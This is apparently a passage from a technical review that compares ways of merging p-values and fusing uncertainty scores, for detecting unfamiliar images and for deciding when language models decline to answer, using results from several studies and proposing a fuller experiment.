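In their main comparison, which covers several types of model and three pairs of data sets, Fisher's rule beat the better of the two statistics in 11 of 15 cases and DoSE did so in 12. Many margins were small compared with the effects of training. For example, two saved versions of one model had the same test likelihood, but Fisher's rule distinguished SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.87 using one and 0.83 using the other.

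A single score outside the merge sometimes did much better. On the same pair of data sets, a PixelCNN++ model reached an AUROC of 0.68 with Fisher's rule and 0.80 with the plain size of the gradient. But the gradient size had an AUROC of only 0.27 for another PixelCNN++ model, with SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, so a developer who relied on it could have been badly misled.

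Bergamin and colleagues assume that their two statistics are independent. For one model, they found a correlation of −0.014 and a good match between the merged statistic and its theoretical distribution. A correlation near zero does not establish independence, as their Gaussian illustration shows. The AUROC comparisons do not depend on this assumption because AUROC depends only on the order of the merged values, but the assumption matters when a developer uses the theoretical distribution to set a threshold.

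### Which rule fits which scores?

In these experiments, the choice of merging rule mattered less than the choice of scores. With all scores included and false-alarm rates matched, Algorithm 1 detected about one percentage point more of the unfamiliar images than Bonferroni on average across the 16 cases of Magesh and colleagues. It was never worse, and its largest advantage was 3.5 points, on DenseNet with SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. This suggests that unfamiliar images often raised several scores together, since the Simes rule detects more than the smallest p-value alone only when more than one p-value is low.

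Bonferroni may still be the better choice for a developer who needs the guarantee. The matched thresholds don't reflect the dependence correction, which makes only Algorithm 1's thresholds stricter. Under the guaranteed thresholds, Algorithm 1 can catch an image that Bonferroni misses only if at least four of the eleven p-values are low, as the earlier comparison showed.

Haroush and colleagues compared Simes and Fisher across channels and layers, using either the maximum or the mean to reduce each channel's grid of numbers to a single value. The table shows average detection on the benchmark.

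| Rule across channels | Rule across layers | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered performance by 5 to 10 points, whichever rules were applied afterward. Among the detectors that used the maximum, three of the four combinations of rules were within about a point of each other. Haroush and colleagues chose the best combination on the same benchmark they used to compare it with other detectors, so its 96.4% is slightly optimistic. The two runners-up, at 95.3%, would still have beaten the summed Gram scores.

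Using many layers mattered far more. The best version that used only one layer near the end of the network detected 64.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points across cases.

Simes probably did better across channels because the channels are strongly correlated, not because only a few of them show signs of an unfamiliar image. When Haroush and colleagues kept a random 5% of the channels in each layer, detection fell only from 96.4% to 94.5%. If only a few channels had shown the signs, random selection would usually have removed most of those channels.

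Bergamin and colleagues' results also match the pattern in the normal example. Fisher's rule did better than the harmonic mean when both the typicality and sensitivity statistics were informative. For one model trained on FashionMNIST, typicality was at chance level. In that case, the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest p-value, had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.860 for Fisher's rule and 0.911 for the sensitivity statistic alone.

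### Unfamiliar images that merged rules miss

Merging p-values from many layers works badly when unfamiliar images closely resemble familiar ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both contain small photographs of objects, but of different classes. A network's early layers detect basic features such as edges, which the two data sets share, so their p-values mostly add noise. Later layers respond to features of particular classes and are more likely to reveal the difference.

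Haroush and colleagues tested this by varying the weight Fisher's rule gives the last layer. They compared the results with the largest class probability, the same signal as the lack of confidence in the tenancy example. The table shows detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the two networks and, for the similar data sets, over both directions.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | The 18 benchmark cases |
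|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 27.6% | 46.8% |
| Merged, 5% of weight on last layer | 17.3% | 96.7% |
| Merged, 25% of weight on last layer | 23.2% | 94.2% |
| Merged, 50% of weight on last layer | 23.1% | 72.2% |

A single confidence score did better on average on the similar data sets. With DenseNet, CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and 5% of the weight on the last layer, the merged detector caught 4.8% of CIFAR-10 images, about as many as random guessing would. But on a set of random-noise images, the same network's confidence score caught none, while the merged detector caught them all. A rule that uses both could cover both kinds of failure, with some loss of power on each.

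Part of the drop at 50% comes from having too few images to compute the ranks. For ResNet34 with CIFAR-100, detection fell to zero in all three benchmark cases. The last layer has 100 channels, and Haroush and colleagues had only 500 images per class to rank them against. Familiar and unfamiliar images therefore often received the same lowest possible value, and no threshold could separate them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

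Some benchmark images are also easy to detect for reasons that have little to do with their content. The 18 cases use LSUN photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Max-Simes-Fisher caught 97.2% of these but only 47.8% of LSUN images cropped to that size. Bergamin and colleagues found a similar effect when they shrank CelebA faces with different interpolation methods. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, Fisher's rule had an AUROC of 0.54 with one method and 0.94 with another. With the first method, typicality had an AUROC of 0.39, which is worse than chance. The sensitivity statistic alone had an AUROC of 0.66, and merging it with typicality lowered this to 0.54.

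## Do merged p-values help language models decide when not to answer?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of merged p-values on language models, applying the algorithm of Magesh and colleagues to question answering with four uncertainty scores. Merging protected against relying on a bad score, but on average it gained at most about two percentage points over a good one. The four scores are much alike, since they all measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly.

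### Four measures of disagreement

The model first generates 20 answers to the question by random sampling, and each score summarises their disagreement in a different way.

Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, by checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other. With $P(C_i)$ for the probability of group $i$, the score is

$$-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all 20 answers mean the same thing and about 0.69 if there are two equally likely meanings. Alpha semantic entropy also uses groups of equivalent answers, but it forms them with a partly random clustering method.

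The spectral eigenvalue score avoids a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers match. It treats the answers as points in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers, and computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected. The score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,1-\lambda_i).$$

If the answers form three groups, identical within each group and entirely different between groups, the score is 3. The score therefore acts as a count of meanings, though it can be fractional.

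Lexical similarity adds up the word overlap between pairs of answers, measured by ROUGE-L. A low value indicates uncertainty, so the score has to be negated before ranking.

### Detection at a 10% false-rejection rate

Li and colleagues used four open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, with 9,960 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,983 questions from CoQA's conversations about a passage. Each calibration set held 1,000 prompts that met a standard of at least 18 acceptable answers out of 20. The table gives the percentage of failing prompts that each method caught while rejecting 10% of the prompts that met the standard, averaged over ten random calibration sets.

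| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | Alpha semantic entropy | Spectral eigenvalue | Lexical similarity | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 51.5 | 56.3 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 54.5 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 80.8 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 29.6 | 86.5 |
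| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 75.9 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 57.3 | 88.0 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 86.6 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 45.2 | 90.9 |
| Average | 67.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 53.0 | 76.1 |

The merged rule was best in three of the eight settings, all on TriviaQA, by margins of 0.5 to 1.4 points. On CoQA it trailed the best single score by up to 4.4 points, but it was not the worst in any of the eight settings.

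The merged rule's average is only 0.7 points above that of the spectral eigenvalue or alpha semantic entropy alone. Its benefit is clearer in the worst settings. Each of those two scores fell about 7 points short of the best single score in at least one setting, while the merged rule never fell more than 4.4 points short.

Li and colleagues stress the comparison with the worst score in each setting, which the merged rule beat by about 14 points or more on CoQA and 30 or more on TriviaQA. This comparison overstates the practical benefit, because a developer can identify a bad score and leave it out. A developer who labels prompts to find good ones for the calibration set also finds the failing ones, and can use both to see that lexical similarity works poorly on TriviaQA. In out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, a developer may have no examples of unfamiliar inputs and so no way to tell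 which score is bad.

Merging looks better when measured by AUROC, where it led in six of eight settings. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on CoQA, merging had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.904 for lexical similarity, but it caught 4.4 points fewer failing prompts at a 10% false-rejection rate. Its higher AUROC must come from other false-rejection rates, which matter less to a developer who has chosen 10%.

### Mathematics questions

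Li and colleagues tested two small instruction-tuned models on SVAMP and GSM8K, two collections of arithmetic word problems. One score did better than the merged rule every time.

| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | Alpha semantic entropy | Spectral eigenvalue | Lexical similarity | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8 | 53.9 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| SVAMP, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 65.1 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
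| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 57.6 | 40.2 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 91.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.5 | 43.1 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 86.0 |

Lexical similarity caught no failing prompts, although its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85. Ties probably explain this. The score compares only the distinct final numbers, and two different numbers share no words, so one wrong answer among 20 can give a prompt the most extreme value. Li and colleagues note that more than 10% of the good prompts may have a wrong answer among the 20. If so, any threshold that catches a failing prompt also rejects more than 10% of the good ones.

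In some settings, the merged rule scored 3.0 to 6.5 points below the spectral eigenvalue alone, as usually happens when weak scores are included. Over all 12 settings, the spectral eigenvalue alone averages 82.0% and the merged rule 81.0%. The mathematics results are less precise. For Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K, only 27 good prompts remained to measure the false-rejection rate, so a single prompt changes it by almost 4 points.

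### The thresholds behind these numbers

The experiment's main limitation is that these detection rates come from thresholds scaled to reach 10%, not from the rule with the proven guarantee.

With $\epsilon=1$, the theorem's thresholds run from 0.6% to 2.4%. If the scores were independent or identical, rejecting 10% of good prompts would require thresholds about four times as high, from 2.5% to 10%. In either case, the theorem's thresholds would reject only about 2.4% of good prompts.

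We can roughly estimate its detection rate at that level by assuming that the merged evidence is normally distributed for both good and failing prompts, with equal spread. For Llama-3.1-8B, detection would fall from 88% to about 68% on TriviaQA and from 65% to about 38% on CoQA. Recalibration would reduce detection much less. With 1,000 prompts split in half, it allows a threshold of about 8%, where the same method gives an estimated detection rate of 85% on TriviaQA.

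At a 10% false-rejection rate, the system also answers many prompts that fail the standard. Between 2,500 and 3,700 prompts in each set met it. If 3,000 of the TriviaQA questions did, the tested rule with Llama-3.1-8B would answer 2,700 of these and about 840 of the other 6,960. It would decline almost two thirds of all questions, and 24% of those it answered would fail the standard.

### Labels and scores from the same answers

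Detection probably looks easier in this experiment than it would be in use, because the same 20 answers supply both the scores and the label. If the answers split evenly between two conflicting meanings, at most about half can match the reference answer, so the prompt counts as failing. The same split also makes all four scores high.

If 12 of the 20 answers are right, the prompt counts as failing, so rejecting it counts as a success, although the user would have received a right answer 60% of the time. A fairer test would judge an answer that wasn't used to compute the scores.

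Scoring answers by word overlap can also undervalue those that rephrase the reference. Li and colleagues report that on FactCHD, another data set, ROUGE-L scores were so low that they could not collect enough good prompts. They suggest using a language model as the judge instead.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, all four scores are low, and no merging rule can reveal the error. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show that such answers can be common. For a substantial fraction of TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-4B's answers had a semantic entropy of about zero, and these included both right and wrong answers.

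Phillips and colleagues therefore added a different kind of score, a correctness probe. The probe is a logistic regression that uses the model's internal activations from just before it starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be right. It gave different scores to questions that all had zero semantic entropy, and often gave the wrong answers a higher risk. Across four models on TriviaQA, the rank correlation between the probe and semantic entropy was only 0.34 to 0.54.

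A second logistic regression combined the probe with each of three entropy-based scores. The experiment used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three sets, one on trivia and two on medicine or biology. A language model judged the answers. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | Alone | Combined with the probe |
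|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood per token | 0.643 | 0.731 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.693 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.763 | 0.758 |

The semantic entropy probe predicts from the model's activations whether semantic entropy will be high, without generating extra answers. The correctness probe alone averages 0.727, so most of the improvement in the first row came from that probe.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy alone. This is true of the two scores that take less compute, but the evidence for semantic entropy, the strongest score, is mixed. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC in seven of 12 cases. It also widened the gap between the target error rate and the rate achieved on test questions in seven of 12. But the combination did better in seven of 12 on a measure of the whole trade-off between errors and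 abstention.

The way the combination was trained may explain some of the losses. The second regression was trained on the probe's predictions for the same questions used to train the probe. Those predictions look more accurate than they would on new questions, so the regression would give the probe too much weight. The results for Ministral-8B on medical questions fit this explanation. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe 0.569, but the combination reached only 0.628. Each test set had about 150 questions, though, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

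The choice of merging rule would matter for these questions. When the model always gives the same answer, its semantic entropy is exactly zero, which gives a conformal p-value of 1. With two scores, Bonferroni uses only the smaller p-value, so this 1 has no effect. But the Cauchy combination becomes 1 regardless of the probe's score, and twice the arithmetic mean is always at least 1. Under either of those two rules, the system would answer every such question.

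### Internal geometry

Xu and colleagues also look inside the model, but they adjust its confidence before setting a conformal threshold. They assume that an answer is more reliable when stored knowledge visibly shapes it. Much of a language model's factual knowledge appears to lie in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Their method turns this idea into a score in four steps.

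1. For each generated token, it follows the internal vector used to predict that token through the layers. It records how much each MLP block contributes to the vector, how far the vector's direction turns, and how close that direction is to the average directions for right and wrong answers. A model with 32 layers yields 252 numbers for each token.
2. It reduces these to two Mahalanobis distances, one from the tokens of right answers and one from those of wrong answers.
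3. A decision-tree model, trained on labelled answers, combines the two distances with the token's probability into an adjusted confidence.
4. The perplexity formula turns the adjusted confidences of all the tokens into one uncertainty score for the answer.

This method learns a fusion rule and then recalibrates. Half of each data set was the reference for the distances, 30% trained the decision trees, 10% set the threshold and 10% was for testing. Because the fusion rule never saw the calibration questions, the limit on abstention is valid, unlike the bound on correctness.

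Xu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six data sets, which included search queries, science questions and mathematics. In all 18 combinations of model and data set, the adjusted score had the highest AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, or tied for it. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.68 for perplexity and 0.70 for SAR, a version of the likelihood score that gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. An embedding-distance score called ATRMD averaged only 0.55, barely better than chance. With the conformal threshold, accuracy among the answered questions averaged 75.0%, the highest of the methods compared.

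The comparison doesn't show that this is a better way to fuse scores. The adjusted score was trained on labelled answers, while the competing scores in the main comparison were not. Xu and colleagues address this by training the same kind of decision-tree model on each competing score separately, which often made the score slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because transforming a single score that already orders answers sensibly is unlikely to help much. The comparison lacks a decision-tree model trained on perplexity, semantic entropy and embedding distance together. Without it, the gain could come from the geometric signals, from combining several signals with labels, or from both.

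Fusion can also make ranking worse. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), Saka, of the legal-software vendor JudicialMind, asked two language models to rate each paragraph of facts in 200 human-rights cases, then fused each case's ratings into one prediction. Fusion lowered the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.783 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.830 to 0.816 for Claude Opus 4.8, while conformal coverage still met its targets.

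### Rank fusion on medical text

Rank fusion of distance and confidence comes closest to the scores in the tenancy example. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* tested it on eight classification tasks, using the HUQ method described earlier. In the table, 0 means the method is no better than abstaining at random and 1 means it works perfectly.

| Task | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Rank fusion |
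|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Medical codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Depression, essays | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Depression, social media | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Anxiety, letters | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Anxiety, descriptions | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| Anxiety, COVID data | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Fusion helped on two tasks, where both scores were informative and about equally good. On outpatient diagnosis, where distance was useless, fusion matched confidence alone. On the five mental-health tasks, fusion never beat the better of the two scores, although results varied so much between runs that most of the differences mean little.

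Averaging p-values would probably show much the same pattern, although HUQ is more complicated than a plain average of ranks. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* also reports that replacing the Mahalanobis distance with RDE, another density-based score, raised the fused result on outpatient diagnosis from 0.40 to 0.47, the best of any method on that task.

### Fusion when the training data differ

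These medical results come from scores trained and tested on the same kind of text. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, measured how a fused score performs on data that differs from its training data. They trained scores on 1,800 examples at a time, kept the test question sets fixed, and made the training data less and less similar to them.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions with short answers. Sequence probability is the probability that the model gives to its whole answer. It needs no training, so its result is the same in every column. The methods in the next two rows use HUQ to combine it with a trained score based on Mahalanobis distance. The last row shows a method that Stacey and colleagues designed after seeing how the others failed. Again, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

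| Score | Trained on the same set | Several other sets | One other set, same task | Several sets, other task | One set, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| HUQ, distance | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| HUQ, relative distance | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Fusion did slightly better than sequence probability when the training data matched the test data, and far worse when they did not. Across this model and Gemma-2-9B, four existing fusion methods beat sequence probability on mismatched data in only one of 32 comparisons, by 0.02. A developer who tested only on matching data would have chosen fusion, then lost most of the score's value if the data changed after deployment.

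Hybrid Back-Off avoids most of the loss by changing the weights of its scores. It combines a probe of the model's middle layers with sequence probability, and uses a question's distance from the training data only to set their weights, relying more on sequence probability as the distance grows. Ordinary merging rules don't make this adjustment, so Bonferroni would continue to abstain whenever the trained score had a low p-value, however unreliable that score had become.

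The published version of Hybrid Back-Off ranks each score within the whole test set, so a developer would need a separate reference set to recalibrate it for single questions. The method also relies on sequence probability being informative, but on summaries and other long answers, sequence probability did no better than chance. On those tasks, neither Stacey and colleagues' method nor the older ones had much success under distribution shift.

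### Calibration prompts from two question sets

One experiment by Li and colleagues seems to address distribution shift for merged p-values. They calibrated the merged rule on 3,000 prompts pooled from CoQA and TriviaQA, then tested it on each dataset separately and on both together.

The results changed little on the separate sets. Compared with using 1,000 calibration prompts from the matching set, detection rose by 0.9 to 2.5 points on CoQA. On TriviaQA, it rose by less than one point for three models and fell by 3.6 points for Mistral-7B. Merging did better when the test questions were also mixed.

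| Model, tested on both sets together | Best single score | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 78.5% | 81.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 80.9% | 84.2% |

This is the strongest result for merging on text. The rule beat the best single score by about 3 points on three models, and on average it detected 2 points more than the spectral eigenvalue. This is probably because lexical similarity works well for some models on CoQA but badly on TriviaQA, so no single score suits both kinds of question.

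Li and colleagues suggest that calibration data from another source may improve performance, but a larger calibration set could also explain the gains. When they instead used 5,000 prompts from the matching set, detection on CoQA was higher than with the pooled prompts for three of four models. On TriviaQA it was lower for three of four, and most of the differences were about a point or less.

The experiment does not show whether the false-rejection rate holds under a distribution shift, because every comparison again scaled the thresholds to reach 10% on the test prompts. This scaling removes any error in the overall rejection rate, so the calibration set affects the result only through the relative weights of the four scores. The calibration set also always included prompts from the dataset under test. One could test the guarantee by calibrating on CoQA alone, keeping those thresholds,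 and counting how many good TriviaQA prompts the system rejects.

### The missing comparison

A search of preprints found no study that compares conformal merging with rank averaging or weighted fusion of density and softmax confidence on text. Li and colleagues compare their merged rule only with single scores. Xu and colleagues compare a learned fusion rule with single scores, and Dong and Shinnou calibrate one score at a time. The studies of rank fusion do not set a conformal threshold.

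A paper on image classifiers comes close to joining the two approaches. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) turns a confidence score and a second score from the network into p-values $s_m$ and $s_r$ and combines them as

$$w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r,$$

with the weight $w$ tuned on validation data. With $w=\tfrac12$, this puts cases in the same order as Fisher's rule. The paper uses the result only to rank images, because the two p-values depend on each other. Recalibration would turn it into a valid test, on text as well as on images.

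The missing experiment would test every abstention rule on the same scores and data. For each question, the system would compute perplexity, Mahalanobis distance, lack of confidence and perhaps semantic entropy. The experiment would use one set of questions to fit the scores and any weights, another to supply the ranks, and a third to set the thresholds. It would compare the best single score, Bonferroni, Hommel, a recalibrated rank average, a recalibrated weighted product and a logistic regression trained on right and wrong answers. The best single score must be chosen on separate data, because choosing it on the test questions would give it an unfair advantage.

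An evaluation should report each rule's detection rate when all the rules reject the same share of good test questions, say 5%, to compare how well they order questions. It should also report each rule's detection rate and actual false-rejection rate at the thresholds the rule would use in practice. For Bonferroni and Hommel, the difference between the two detection rates would measure how much detection they lose by allowing for any dependence among the p-values.

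The test set would have to be larger than those in most of these studies. If two rules disagree on 10% of the failing questions, the difference between their detection rates has a standard error of about 2.6 points with 150 such questions and 0.6 points with 2,500. Only the larger set could reliably reveal differences as small as those Li and colleagues found. Measuring a 5% false-rejection rate with a standard error of half a point would take about 2,000 good questions.

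To test the effect of distribution shift, the experiment would keep every threshold fixed and change the good questions, for example from trivia to questions about a passage, or from typed to dictated questions. It would record the new false-rejection rates, then reset the thresholds to make those rates equal again and compare detection. If a rule's detection recovers, the rule only needs a new threshold; otherwise, it has lost its ability to rank questions. The labels should also separate unfamiliar questions from wrong answers, because distance scores may help detect unfamiliar questions but, as the ATRMD results suggest, do little to detect wrong answers.
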